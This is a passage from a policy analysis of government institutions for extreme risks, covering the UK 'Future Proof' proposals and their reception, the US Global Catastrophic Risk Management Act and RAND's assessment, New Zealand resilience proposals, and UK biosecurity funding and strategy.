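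Some of the report's smaller recommendations matter more than their cost suggests. One is for clinical metagenomics, which means sequencing all the DNA in a patient's sample and comparing it with a database of known pathogens. Ord and colleagues argued that it would have immediately shown Covid-19 to be a new relative of the SARS virus. Another concerns the Ministry of Defence's definition of an autonomous system, which requires the system to understand "higher-level intent and direction". No existing weapon could do this, so a treaty that used the British definition would not have covered any existing weapons.

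*Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach* (Ord, 2021), a working paper of the Future of Humanity Institute, went further than *Future Proof* on biology. It suggested that Britain "discreetly push" for regulation of DNA synthesis, study how to restrict synthesis to a handful of providers worldwide, and license amateur laboratories. *Future Proof* omits the last two ideas and the word "discreetly". This is only weak evidence of concealed demands, because the institute published the working paper, *Future Proof* recommends it, and licensing would be a routine reform.

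### What it would cost

The nine yearly costs add up to £53.4 million, and the prize would add a one-time £3 million. About two-thirds of the yearly sum, £35 million, would buy computing time for AI researchers. Ord and colleagues wanted this to support medical research, energy efficiency and open-source alternatives to commercial AI models, as well as safety. Without the computing time, the yearly total is £18.4 million.

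The £53.4 million total includes some money twice. The £8.3 million for the chief risk officer and the three lines of defence is rounded from £8.26 million in Ord's working paper. About £4.1 million of that pays for the staff and offices of the three lines. The other £4.14 million is a fund for the chief risk officer's first projects, and six of the seven priced projects in it are also priced separately in *Future Proof*.

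| Project | Working paper | *Future Proof* |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking AI progress | £570,000 | £600,000 |
| AI experts in government | £1.62m | £1.5m |
| Biosecurity liaison officer | £318,000 | £1m, with a leadership council |
| Defence Software Safety Authority | £538,000 | £5m |
| Red team | £788,000 | £800,000 |
| Stress-testing | £202,000 | £200,000 |
| Guidance on AI and cyber security | £101,000 | Not listed |
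| Total | £4.14m | £9.1m |

Removing the overlap of about £4 million lowers the yearly total to roughly £49.4 million. The cost given for the defence authority rose more than ninefold between the two documents, and neither explains the increase.

Ord was also inconsistent about whether the fund was a yearly cost. His summary describes £4.12 million "annually" for the three lines and a separate fund for "initial changes", which sounds like a single payment. Later he gives the whole £8.26 million as an annual cost. The fund was more likely meant to be annual, because most of it would pay salaries.

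The nine recommendations without a price are a larger source of uncertainty. The working paper puts the initial cost of five of them at zero because they are changes of policy: DNA screening, the nuclear promise, the weapons definition, the discount rate and the treaty. The other four, the grid study and the three research programmes, could be expensive. Elsewhere, *Future Proof* gives one more price, about £100 for each metagenomic sample. At that rate, testing 100,000 patients a year would cost £10 million.

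Ord and colleagues also wanted countries, once their finances allowed, to commit a share of national income to managing extreme risks, as NATO members do for defence. They did not suggest a percentage, but even 0.1 per cent of Britain's GDP would have been more than £2 billion in 2021, about forty times the cost of all the priced items combined. Their claim that a government could make a great deal of progress with "tens of millions" therefore describes a first stage. It seems fair for the new offices, but it is little guide to what those offices might later ask the Treasury to spend.

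### The three lines of defence

Many companies, especially banks, manage risk in three layers. The people who run a business handle its risks, a separate risk department checks their work, and auditors check both. Ord and colleagues wanted the government to copy this arrangement:

1. *Risk units in departments.* Eight new units, with two to six officials each, would manage particular extreme risks from day to day. They would cover AI, biological security, extreme climate change, defence and cyber security, the electricity grid, research, the government's own risk management, and international work. Ministers would remain accountable for the risks assigned to their departments.
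2. *An Office of Risk Management under a chief risk officer.* The office would check that departments' plans were good enough, help to improve them, and regularly assess how vulnerable the country was.
3. *A National Extreme Risks Institute.* This would be independent of the government and accountable to Parliament. Its experts would make their own assessments, look for weaknesses in departments' plans, and identify risks that no minister clearly owned.

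Suppose a solar storm could disable the electricity grid. Two officials in the business department would prepare the plan with the grid's operators. The chief risk officer's staff would review it and could tell the minister that it was inadequate. The institute would test the plan against its own scenarios and might report that everyone had underestimated how long repairs would take. The chief risk officer would then be responsible for implementing the institute's recommendations.

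The whole structure would employ 48 people (24 in the units, 11 in the office and 13 in the institute), according to the staffing tables in Ord's working paper. The chief risk officer would earn £120,000 a year.

The officer would have power to assign risks to ministers and to "hold them to account" for their response. This would be unusual for a British official, because the prime minister normally decides which minister is responsible for what, and civil servants answer to ministers. Ord and colleagues did not say what would happen if a minister refused a risk or ignored a bad review. They proposed no power to overrule ministers, take money from their departments or give orders to the public. The officer would depend mainly on rank and political support, and Ord wrote that the post would need "substantial clout". The power counts as part of a routine reform because it would leave ordinary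 law and parliamentary review in place.

Ord thought that the office should ideally be an extension of the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the emergency planning staff inside the Cabinet Office, but also that the officer's team should ideally be a public body outside any department. Doing both would have meant moving the secretariat out of the Cabinet Office or splitting it, and he did not discuss either option.

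Another difficulty is that Ord and colleagues suggested the head of the institute might chair the committee overseeing the officer. The institute would then recommend changes, supervise the officer who carried them out and audit the results, which would weaken the independence that the third line is supposed to provide. Their alternative, a parliamentarian as chair, avoids this problem. They also offered a cheaper third line, in which the National Audit Office would do the auditing, but thought that office would lack expertise in extreme risks.

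### Faults in the risk register

The National Security Risk Assessment is the government's confidential assessment of the main emergencies Britain could face. The government publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. Ord and colleagues thought Britain assessed these risks reasonably well by international standards, but found three technical faults.

The assessment tended to leave out future risks and low-probability ones, which include most of the dangers that existential-risk organizations study. It also relied on an unclear idea, the "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is roughly the worst version of an event that officials consider reasonable to plan for. A reader may mistake this for the worst that could happen. The assessment also rated likelihood and impact without a robust check on how well existing defences would work. Two hazards with the same ratings can need very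 different amounts of money if the country has prepared for only one.

"Future Proof" used Covid-19 as its main evidence. According to the register, a new infectious disease other than influenza could lead to "up to 100 fatalities". The peer who opened the House of Lords (2023) debate on extreme risks compared that estimate with some 211,000 deaths. Ord and colleagues attributed the estimate of 100 to the most recent register, but a Lords committee later attributed it to the 2017 edition. The government had published a newer edition in December 2020.

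The estimate was badly wrong, but it was not the government's only estimate for a pandemic. Officials had ranked a pandemic among the highest risks for a decade, but they expected it to be influenza. They erred because they divided pandemics into influenza, which they took very seriously, and other new diseases, which they expected to stay small. A planner who asked what any fast-spreading respiratory disease might do would have been less likely to make this mistake.

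The working paper describes an earlier case of the same habit. The government added volcanic ash to its assessment only in 2012, after Icelandic eruptions in 2010 and 2011, although records from the 1700s already suggested that such an event was highly probable. Ord feared that officials would now prepare for another coronavirus and neglect other dangers. He estimates that an engineered pandemic is more than 300 times as likely as a natural one to cause an existential catastrophe this century. The case for a broader register does not depend on these estimates, which are very uncertain.

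### The discount rate

When British officials compare the costs and benefits of a policy, they follow the Treasury's *Green Book*, which generally reduces future values by 3.5 per cent for each year of delay. The Treasury builds this rate from four numbers:

r = δ + L + μg

Here δ is pure time preference, the preference for having something sooner simply because it is sooner. The Treasury sets it at 0.5 per cent. L is a 1 per cent allowance for the chance that a catastrophe will wipe out the benefits. The last term reflects the assumption that people will be richer in future, so an extra pound will matter less to them. Growth, g, is 2 per cent a year, and μ, which measures how quickly the value of an extra pound falls as people get richer, is 1. The three terms add up to 3.5 per cent.

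Ord and colleagues argued that people should not count for less just because they live later, so they wanted to set pure time preference at zero. This would lower the *Green Book* discount rate from 3.5 to 3 per cent. The present value of a £1 million benefit in 30 years would rise from about £356,000 to £412,000, or by about 16 per cent. The rate already declines for benefits more than 30 years away, and they wanted it to decline faster.

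They also argued that the formula does not work for major disasters, which could make people poorer. Suppose a disaster shrank the economy by 2 per cent a year. With no pure time preference, the formula would give 0 + 1 − 2, or −1 per cent. Money would then be worth more in the future than today, because the people who received it would need it more. An official who used the ordinary rate would underestimate the value of helping them.

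A lower discount rate would affect every public project with distant benefits, including railways and flood defences. It is one of the most far-reaching items on the list, although it has no price. Shulman and Thornley's package of prevention measures passed a cost-benefit test even at a rate of 7 per cent, so a lower rate would matter more for measures that mainly protect people a century from now.

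### Parliament takes up the idea

The House of Lords set up a committee on risk planning in October 2020, eight months before *Future Proof* appeared. The committee's twelve members included Lord Rees, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Lord Browne, a visiting researcher there. Both praised *Future Proof* in its opening pages. The centre sent the committee written evidence co-written by Tom Hobson, who later joined Corry in criticizing existential security. Cassidy Nelson, who wrote part of the biosecurity section of *Future Proof*, gave evidence in person.

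These connections probably helped the idea, but the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee also heard from many other people. It took evidence from 85 witnesses and received 99 written submissions for *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). After Covid-19, people could want a chief risk officer without worrying about human extinction. The Government Actuary's Department's *Should the UK have a Chief Risk Officer?* (2022) refers to "several calls" for the post.

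The committee's report, published in December 2021, recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, outside any department and headed by a chief risk officer. The office would set standards, audit the government's preparations and commission research, with advice from a standing council of experts. This combined the second and third lines of defence in one body. The peers did not propose that the officer assign risks to ministers. Ministers would instead sign annual reports on their preparations, which Parliament would debate and a new committee of both houses would examine.

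The peers also used "extreme risk" more loosely than Ord and colleagues, who had reserved it for dangers with global reach. The Lords' definition, as quoted by the Government Actuary's Department, is a high-impact event that would cause "widespread damage to many aspects of our society". The committee's case studies included a volcanic eruption and a damaged reservoir in Derbyshire. The chief risk officer had become a way to manage national emergencies in general, and people could support the post without accepting a claim about human survival.

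### The civil service objects

In January 2022 two of the government's most senior officials questioned the proposal before the House of Commons' Public Accounts Committee. As Civil Service World reported, Alex Chisholm, the top official at the Cabinet Office, feared that departments would come to see risk as "somebody else's problem". He also doubted that one person could be an authority on the roughly 130 types of risk in the National Risk Register. Sir Chris Wormald, his counterpart at the health department, said he did not think the post could work like a bank's chief risk officer. Meg Hillier, who chaired the committee, saw "real institutional resistance" and pointed out that the government already had a chief medical officer and a chief scientific adviser.

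Chisholm's objection is partly fair. Ord and colleagues called the chief risk officer a "single point of accountability", but they also said that ministers would stay accountable for their own risks. After a disaster, the officer and ministers could blame each other. Ord and colleagues tried to prevent this by putting the risk units inside departments. The problem would be smaller if the officer were accountable only for the quality of the checking. The objection about expertise is weaker. Auditors examine hospitals and warships without being doctors or admirals, and the officer would mainly ask whether a competent plan existed.

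The government replied to the Lords on 17 March 2022. In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers agreed "with the principle" of stronger accountability but postponed a decision on the chief risk officer to wait for an internal review of crisis management and the public inquiry into Covid-19. They also repeated the officials' worry that the post might weaken the accountability of people who already managed risks.

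The government refused only two of the Lords' recommendations. One would have legally required operators of critical infrastructure to publish audited continuity plans, and the other would have paid volunteers for workdays they missed during an emergency. The government only delayed the chief risk officer, who would not have compelled businesses or anyone else outside government to act.

Reform of the risk assessment went better. The Cabinet Office promised to consider several scenarios for a risk where this would reduce uncertainty, and to update the assessment continuously. Officials would look up to five years ahead for some risks, although they thought forecasts of deliberate attacks became too uncertain after two years. They would assess long-running problems separately from sudden emergencies. On vulnerability, they promised only to consider a more focused approach and to explain more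 clearly how they already took vulnerability into account. They did not adopt the 15-year assessments the Lords had wanted for unlikely but serious risks.

Within days, the Public Accounts Committee renewed the call for a chief risk officer. *MPs renew call for government to create chief risk officer role* (Markson, 2022) reported the committee's complaint that nobody in government had the job of "forming an overarching view of whole system risks". The MPs wanted an independent officer with the seniority to challenge department leaders and the authority to set direction and coordinate resources. They compared the role to those of the chief medical and scientific officers. This was less than Ord and colleagues had asked for, because the officer would advise and challenge senior leaders but not assign risks to ministers.

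### What the government created instead

The government had already chosen a different post, a head of the risk management profession, which came from a review of pandemic procurement. The head works in the government's finance function and leads the civil servants who specialize in risk. Ministers also reorganized the Cabinet Office. In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), the government's representative described a new resilience directorate and a separate crisis unit named after COBR, the government's emergency committee. The witnesses at a later Public Accounts Committee hearing on extreme weather included the head of the risk profession and the directors of resilience and the COBR unit.

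One of *Future Proof*'s concerns was that urgent business pushes preparation aside. Separating long-term planning from crisis response addressed this. But all three posts are inside the government, so they do not provide the independent audit expected from the third line. The head of a profession also has no evident authority to tell a minister that a plan is inadequate.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience called the government's Resilience Framework, which set out its plans for this work, "a promising step". In *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had also welcomed progress, including a statement in the first National AI Strategy that the government took the long-term risk of non-aligned artificial general intelligence seriously. It still hoped for a risk management process that gave extreme risks enough attention.

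The government responded to the Covid inquiry's first report in January 2025. The inquiry's first recommendation was a simpler structure for emergency preparedness across the whole system. According to the UK government's *Module 1 Implementation Update*, ministers considered it complete by June 2025. Their satisfaction with the new structure does not show that anyone outside government had tested it. In 2022, the inquiry had been one of the two reasons for postponing a decision on the chief risk officer.

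In July 2025 the UK government published a Resilience Action Plan. Its first objective is to assess continuously how resilient the country is and to direct money and effort accordingly. It includes work on long-running risks, checks on the resilience system and a comprehensive measure of national resilience. This is close to the vulnerability assessment that "Future Proof" recommended, although the government would be assessing itself.

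The Centre for Long-Term Resilience still recommends the three lines and a chief risk officer. It now calls the third line a National Resilience Institute, and wants Parliament to establish it by statute on the model of the Climate Change Committee, the independent body that advises on Britain's emissions targets. The institute would report to Parliament and have dedicated funding. To abolish it, a later government would have to ask Parliament to change the law.

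## National assessments of catastrophic risk: the American law of 2022 and New Zealand

The US Congress made assessing global catastrophic risk a legal duty while British ministers were putting off a decision about a chief risk officer. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law on 23 December 2022 as a small part of the annual defence bill. The Act assigned the work to two existing officials, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Administrator of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates federal help after disasters.

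### What the Act requires

The Act's definitions appear in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code. It defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, which is narrower than Bostrom's definition because a permanent tyranny would not count. Its definition of "global catastrophic and existential threats" is looser than Bostrom's and includes anything that could destroy critical infrastructure or make it fail systemically. Read literally, that covers a long blackout confined to the United States. The Act's examples are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and deliberate or accidental threats from emerging technologies.

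The Secretary and the Administrator must first assess these risks. They must consult officials from 16 parts of the government, including the State Department and NASA, and report to four congressional committees. The first report was due within a year, with another due every ten years. Each report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences estimated separately. It must also list every potential threat, however unlikely, and include a forecast of whether the overall risk will rise or fall significantly in the next ten years. Where the Secretary cannot estimate something, the report must give the reason and indicate whether more research, money or authority would help.

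Second, the Secretary must add an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan, with a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe. The strategy has to cover public alerts, domestic supplies of essential goods and help from allies, and it should encourage people not to rely on government relief. Planners must assume that several levels of critical infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments are barely functioning, and that the armed forces are at war or otherwise unable to help much.

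FEMA must test the strategy in a national exercise within a year of the annex's completion, and the Secretary must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. The annex has no deadline, so if an administration never finishes it, the other two deadlines never take effect.

Both duties are routine reforms, and neither creates a new coercive power. Under the U.S. Code, the Act may not be read to give the Secretary any new authority except to coordinate the assessments and reports. The Secretary must, however, recommend "additional authorities" that agencies might need to carry out the strategy. This could lead an administration to ask for emergency powers, but Congress would have to grant them in a separate law.

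### What Congress took out

The Act is weaker than the bill that Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced in June 2022. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) describes a version in which the President would have set up an interagency committee within 90 days and sent the assessment to Congress. In both that version and the text first put before Congress, a senior representative of the President would have co-chaired the committee. The final law has no committee and leaves one department to coordinate others of equal rank. It also removes the Director of National Intelligence from the list of officials to consult.

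Congress also removed a second report, which would have examined whether the government's continuity plans were adequate for each risk in the assessment. These are plans for keeping agencies and constitutional leadership working in a disaster.

The senators' version required the assessment to be unclassified and the strategy to be public, though both could have classified parts. The enacted text has neither requirement, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the government has complied.

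### Who argued for it

Organizations concerned with catastrophic risk had some part in the Act, but there is little evidence of their influence. The Senate committee cited the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish group that studies these risks, for its list of current dangers and for the possibility of catastrophic AI abuse. Someone on the committee's staff had evidently read the foundation's work. But the same passage also relies on the government's National Intelligence Council, so the committee may have cited the foundation only because it was convenient.

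ProPublica's *Lobbying by Action Fund on Technology & Emerging Risk* also lists the Senate bill and its House counterpart among the subjects of the fund's paid lobbying, and includes a former deputy chief of staff to a Republican senator among its lobbyists. These records show an attempt to influence Congress, but not whether it changed any votes.

Brad Carson, a former Under Secretary of the Army, and Mike Rogers, a former chairman of the House intelligence committee, urged Congress to pass the bill in Breaking Defense (2022), citing Covid-19 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They called both the risk assessment and the continuity reviews critical steps, but got only half of what they wanted. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* also backed the bill, because governments seemed badly unprepared for major disasters. Peters argued in the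 committee's statement, *Peters Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared for Catastrophic Risks*, that people in Michigan and elsewhere would need federal help. Two years into a pandemic, the bill might have found sponsors without help from existential-risk organizations.

Global Shield, the advocacy group, has worked on how the government uses the Act. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, recommended giving the group $2.32 million over two years for work that would focus first on the United States and Australia. ProPublica's *Lobbying Arrangements* records that Global Shield hired a Washington firm to lobby on emergency planning and global catastrophic risk management.

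Global Shield's funders claim considerably more. According to Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks*, Global Shield held a summit in September 2024 at which members of Congress, FEMA and the research organization RAND discussed the Act. RAND published its assessment afterwards. Founders Pledge's fundraising appeal, *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season*, claims that Global Shield drove congressional action "leading to RAND's assessment". That is hard to believe, because Congress had ordered an assessment in 2022, and the number on RAND's task order dates the order to the 2023 fiscal year, which ended about a year before the summit.

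Founders Pledge also says Global Shield worked with Congress to require a new review of plans for keeping agencies running. This claim is more plausible, since the review would restore part of what Congress removed in 2022, but Founders Pledge paid for the work. Global Shield has since moved on to NATO. *Jobe Solomon*, RUSI's short biography of Global Shield's director of NATO policy, describes a campaign to turn the allies' resilience commitments under Article 3 of the treaty into enforceable standards. These would also be routine reforms, because they would bind governments that had agreed to them.

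### RAND's assessment

The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA passed the analysis to a research centre that RAND runs for the department. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) covered six hazards, which match the Act's examples except that AI replaces emerging technologies in general. For each hazard, they summarized the likelihood and consequences, rated the quality of the evidence, and judged whether the risk would change in the next decade.

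| Hazard | Likelihood | Most serious consequences | Evidence | Next decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Worsens other catastrophes; could destabilize institutions or disempower humans | Little data or rigorous modelling | Seems to be rising, by an unknown amount |
| Asteroids and comets | City-sized damage about every 100 years, country-sized every 100,000, global every 10 million | Possible human extinction | Geological record and observations of nearby objects | Steady or falling |
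| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Billions of deaths, mostly indirect; possible extinction | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Rising |
| Climate change | Warming of 2°C likely; over 4°C less than 1% | Deaths, damaged ecosystems, slower growth | Good near-term temperature forecasts; tipping points uncertain | Rising |
| Pandemics | Natural ones will increase; little basis for estimating others | Mass illness and death, economic and social disruption | Strong for natural pandemics, little for accidents or engineered pathogens | Rising |
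| Supervolcanoes | About every 15,000 years | Environmental damage, then social instability | Clear that eruptions happen; timing and global effects uncertain | Steady or falling |

Willis and colleagues concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising and would probably keep rising. They attributed changes in risk to the pace of technology, the maturity of global governance, failures in human development, and interactions among the hazards.

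The summary of the American assessment gives no total risk for the next 30 years, although the Act asks for one, and part of the chapter on method has the heading "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities". The assessment's figures suggest why a total would have meant little. A supereruption has a chance of about 0.0067 per cent a year, or 0.2 per cent over 30 years. An 80 per cent chance of nuclear war over a century is equivalent to about 38 per cent over 30 years if the yearly risk is constant, while the lowest estimates are close to zero. Any total would therefore depend almost entirely on which estimate of nuclear war was used, even before including a guess about AI. A nuclear war also need not become a global catastrophe, so even an agreed chance of war would not give the chance of catastrophe.

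The assessment lists many ways to reduce each risk, from vaccination to untested ideas such as catching volcanic ash in "stratospheric tents". The list includes pausing AI development until safety protocols exist. Willis and colleagues presented these as options and did not recommend all of them. Their recommendations were more general: fuller risk assessments, federally funded research, international dialogue, and planning that allows for uncertainty that research cannot remove.

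Willis and colleagues also recommended that governments develop plans for these risks when adequate evidence supports the assessments. This could put asteroids ahead of engineered pandemics, because astronomers can count asteroids and nobody has a comparable record of engineered pathogens. Existential-risk organizations tend to worry most about the hazards with the weakest evidence. The advice to plan for irreducible uncertainty partly addresses this problem, but they do not explain in their summary how an official should balance the two recommendations.

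Roger Pielke Jr., who writes on science policy, called the assessment an excellent starting point for discussion and concluded from it that governments may be focusing on the wrong risks. He also called it the US government's own assessment, which is not quite right, because RAND's findings do not necessarily represent the department's views and the law requires a report from the Secretary. Founders Pledge describes RAND's work as the basis for that report. If so, the department probably missed its December 2023 deadline.

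### The planning duties since 2025

As of October 2026, it is not publicly clear whether the department has written the annex or FEMA has held the exercise. The law doesn't require either to be public, so the lack of news is only weak evidence that neither has been done.

The future of FEMA, the agency responsible for much of this work, has been uncertain. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), President Trump expressed interest in "getting rid" of it in the first months of his second term, but his administration then changed course. Eliminating the agency would have moved the costs of disasters to states and households. In September 2025 a House committee voted 57 to 3 for a bill to overhaul FEMA, according to Brett Mattson of the National Association of Counties. The bill still had to pass the full House.

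An executive order of March 2025 had already given state and local governments the main responsibility for disaster preparedness. The consultancy Teneo noted that the order also called for a National Resilience Strategy and revised continuity policies, which could include some of the Act's work. But the order relies on state and local governments, while the Act requires planners to assume that a catastrophe has left those governments largely unable to function. A government could plan for both situations by having states handle hurricanes and keeping a federal strategy for the rare event that disables the states. That strategy would be credible only with enough federal staff and supplies.

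### New Zealand

New Zealand's best-known advocates of such planning are Matt Boyd, who runs a research company and the charity Islands for the Future of Humanity, and Nick Wilson, a professor of public health at the University of Otago. *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance* (Boyd and Wilson, 2025) responds to a draft government briefing, published in August 2025, on the country's long-term resilience to hazards.

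They praised the draft for moving from emergency response toward prevention, for admitting that hazards could be catastrophic, and for treating resilience as a basis of prosperity. They criticized it for concentrating on familiar local dangers and leaving out nuclear war, large volcanic eruptions abroad and engineered pandemics. These critics have a stake in the subject, and they were judging a draft that the government could still have changed.

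Boyd and Wilson argue that New Zealand's main weakness is trade, although the country is far from most likely nuclear targets and grows plenty of food. If a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere stopped most shipping, New Zealand's farms could be undamaged and still run out of fuel for their machinery, then of fertilizer, seeds and spare parts. Smoke from burning cities might also cool the climate and reduce harvests. The loss of fuel would then cause a food problem, which would be harder to manage if communications and payment systems were failing too.

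Several different disasters could start this sequence, including an eruption that covered Southeast Asian ports in ash or a solar storm that disabled shipping's navigation. Boyd and Wilson therefore want to protect basic needs whatever the cause, an all-hazards approach like Sepasspour's. Their proposals, which they call illustrative, include:

- a national food security strategy that covers nuclear winter, volcanic winter and a catastrophic loss of electricity;
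- minimum fuel reserves for farming and transport, and biofuel made from local canola, tallow or wood;
- trusted systems for communicating in a crisis, and ways to pay when digital networks fail;
- vaccine manufacturing with Australia, and plans to keep a severe pandemic out of the country or eliminate it;
- human oversight of AI in critical systems, with "kill switches";
- an independent office, such as a Parliamentary Commissioner for Catastrophic Risk or a chief risk officer.

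All of these are routine reforms, though some would compel businesses. A fuel reserve might require importers to hold more stock, and a rule about kill switches would bind whoever operated the system. Writing the pandemic plan is routine, but carrying it out could mean closing the border and confining people to quarantine. Those would be contingent emergency powers if a statute set their triggers and limits in advance, and possibly exceptional measures if it did not. The same is true of food and fuel rationing, which a government might well need in the scenario Boyd and Wilson describe.

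The independent office could be a parliamentary commissioner, who would report to legislators and could criticize the government from outside. It could also be a chief risk officer on the British model, who would work within the executive and have more influence over departments but less freedom to criticize them publicly.

Boyd and Wilson support the case for spending with a United Nations figure, an average return of $15 for every dollar invested in resilience. This is weaker support than it seems, because estimates of the return on flood defences or earthquake-resistant buildings can be based on many past disasters, but nobody can observe the return on preparing for nuclear winter. Their argument about shared consequences is better, because a fuel reserve would be useful in a trade war or an oil crisis even if no global catastrophe occurred.

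### Paper without action

One objection to national assessments is that governments can write them and then do nothing. Some of Boyd and Wilson's own evidence supports this. In 2015, 187 countries adopted the Sendai Framework, a United Nations programme for reducing disaster risk. A 2023 review found that the costs of disasters were rising and that governments still put response ahead of prevention. Costs can rise because there is more property to destroy, but the neglect of prevention is harder to excuse. The UN's 2024 Pact for the Future acknowledges "rising catastrophic and existential risks" but, according to Boyd and Wilson, has no developed means of acting on them.

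The American law answers the objection on paper, because it requires an assessment, a strategy and a test of that strategy. An exercise would quickly show whether FEMA could feed a region that had no electricity, working telephones or local government. But the law's answer depends on an annex that has no deadline. The ten-year gap between reports is another weakness. Willis and colleagues stressed that nuclear risk can change rapidly because it depends on human decisions, yet the second assessment is not due until 2033.

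Officials may also hesitate because they have too many warnings to act on. *Global existential risks* (2023), a short paper from Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight centre, reduces the debate to how governments should divide "limited attention and money" among threats that differ in likelihood and timing. The paper does not represent official policy, but it is a rare account of how the field's advice looks to the people who receive it.

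The paper sets out the longtermist case for acting now and two objections to it. Some critics think that most familiar existential risks, apart from nuclear war, are too improbable or distant to deserve significant resources. Others argue that neglecting present problems would weaken the institutions that people will need against later dangers. The paper also warns that controversies around the field's leading figures and donors could reduce its appeal and funding. It correctly predicted that existential risk would still come up at the UN's 2024 summit.

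Policy Horizons Canada rejects all-or-nothing thinking but doubts that every threat deserves equal attention, and it leaves its question open. Shulman and Thornley would allocate the money by expected benefit, which requires the probabilities that RAND was reluctant to give. Boyd and Wilson's approach needs fewer probabilities, since a food or fuel plan can be justified by its usefulness in several kinds of disaster. The American annex is similar because it starts from failed infrastructure, whatever the cause. Planning this way suits volcanoes and nuclear war much better than AI. Willis and colleagues listed ways to improve recovery from every other hazard, but marked the category "not applicable" for AI because nobody knew what people would be recovering from.

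## Biosecurity: funding, DNA screening and the Biological Weapons Convention

Biosecurity is protection against dangerous organisms, whether they spread naturally, escape from a laboratory or are released in an attack. Existential-risk organizations worry most about engineered pathogens, because a natural disease seems very unlikely to kill everyone. According to the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), biologists attribute only 31 of the 833 known plant and animal extinctions since 1500 to infectious disease. The report also notes that a very lethal pathogen can kill its hosts before it spreads, so evolution tends to limit lethality, though an engineer might get around that limit. Nelson and Lewis (2020), in *Proposal for a New UK National Institute for Biological Security*, imagine a pathogen with the incubation period of HIV, the lethality of Ebola and the contagiousness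 of measles, which could infect hundreds of millions of people before anyone detected it.

The organizations repeatedly ask governments to fund biosecurity, make one body responsible for it, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. Some also want limits on research that makes pathogens more dangerous. The United States has now gone further in limiting this research than the British reports asked.

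### One body for all biological threats

Nelson and Lewis worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. They wanted Britain to set up a national institute alongside the government, with four tasks:

1. *Countering biological weapons.* The institute would treat them as a security problem comparable to nuclear weapons, and would give more attention to weapons made by states.
2. *Developing defences.* Existing defences against a new disease are either quick to introduce, like social distancing, or highly effective, like vaccines, but not both.
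3. *Promoting responsible biotechnology.* Laboratory accidents caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in Britain in 2007 and the last known cases of smallpox, yet nobody knows much about how often such accidents happen or why.
4. *Building up expertise.* The institute would train specialists and connect officials with academics and companies.

A parliamentary committee called for a national biosecurity centre in December 2020, but the government did not accept the proposal. Ord and colleagues repeated it in *Future Proof* in 2021, estimating that the centre would cost £1 million a year. That would pay for only a small staff, so the centre would have advised and coordinated while other bodies ran the laboratories. They would also have accepted the new UK Health Security Agency taking on the same tasks.

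Two years later, the UK government published its *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023), which aimed to make Britain resilient to a range of biological threats by 2030. The Cabinet Office leads on governance, but nine departments, agencies and units share responsibility for the strategy's 15 outcomes, so Britain still has no single body like the one Nelson and Lewis proposed. Much of the work is nevertheless under way, according to the government's progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026).

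| Proposed task | What Britain had done by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Countering biological weapons | Spent over £5 million in a year on projects in 52 countries; funded the UN's system for investigating alleged attacks |
| Developing defences | Started rapid genetic testing at 18 NHS sites; committed about £1 billion to pandemic preparedness |
| Promoting responsible biotechnology | Issued guidance on DNA screening; set up an expert advisory panel |
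| Building up expertise | Held technical webinars for more than 570 experts across government |

The government has also committed £1.83 billion to a "Network of National Biosecurity Centres". The name resembles that of the 2021 proposal, but the money goes to three existing scientific sites: £1 billion to Weybridge, which studies animal diseases, £580 million to the defence laboratory at Porton Down, and £250 million to Harwell. This is far more than Ord and colleagues asked for, but it pays for laboratories that can identify pathogens faster, rather than for people who would tell ministers if the country's plans were inadequate.

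Clinical metagenomics, the DNA test for unknown pathogens that *Future Proof* recommended, has also made progress. The report proposed a £3 million prize for the first group to turn the test's raw data into results a doctor could use. It considered prizes about ten times as cost-effective as ordinary research funding, partly because contestants overestimate their chances of winning. The government seems to have paid for the service directly instead. It had hoped to reach up to 30 NHS trusts and has reached 18 sites. Those sites diagnose severe respiratory illness in seven hours on average, compared with two or three days for standard tests. *Future Proof* recommended a broader service, in which doctors anywhere in Britain could send in a sample from any patient they could not diagnose.

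In October 2026 ministers announced another organization, the closest yet in form to the institute of 2020. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, mainly in computing, model credits and access to their models. The lab will begin with only the second of the four tasks, early detection and the development of vaccines and treatments. It will also depend on companies whose products may increase the risk it studies, so its independence from them will matter as much as its independence from ministers.

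These measures are all routine reforms, as are pandemic exercises. The Global Priorities Project wanted governments to hold such exercises internationally, with scenarios worse than any natural disease. Britain's Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history, simulated an outbreak of a new virus and involved thousands of people, but it tested only the British response.

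### How a seller checks an order for DNA

In 2002, scientists made poliovirus chemically, without using a sample of the virus. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces modern DNA screening to this experiment, after which private companies began trying to prevent misuse.

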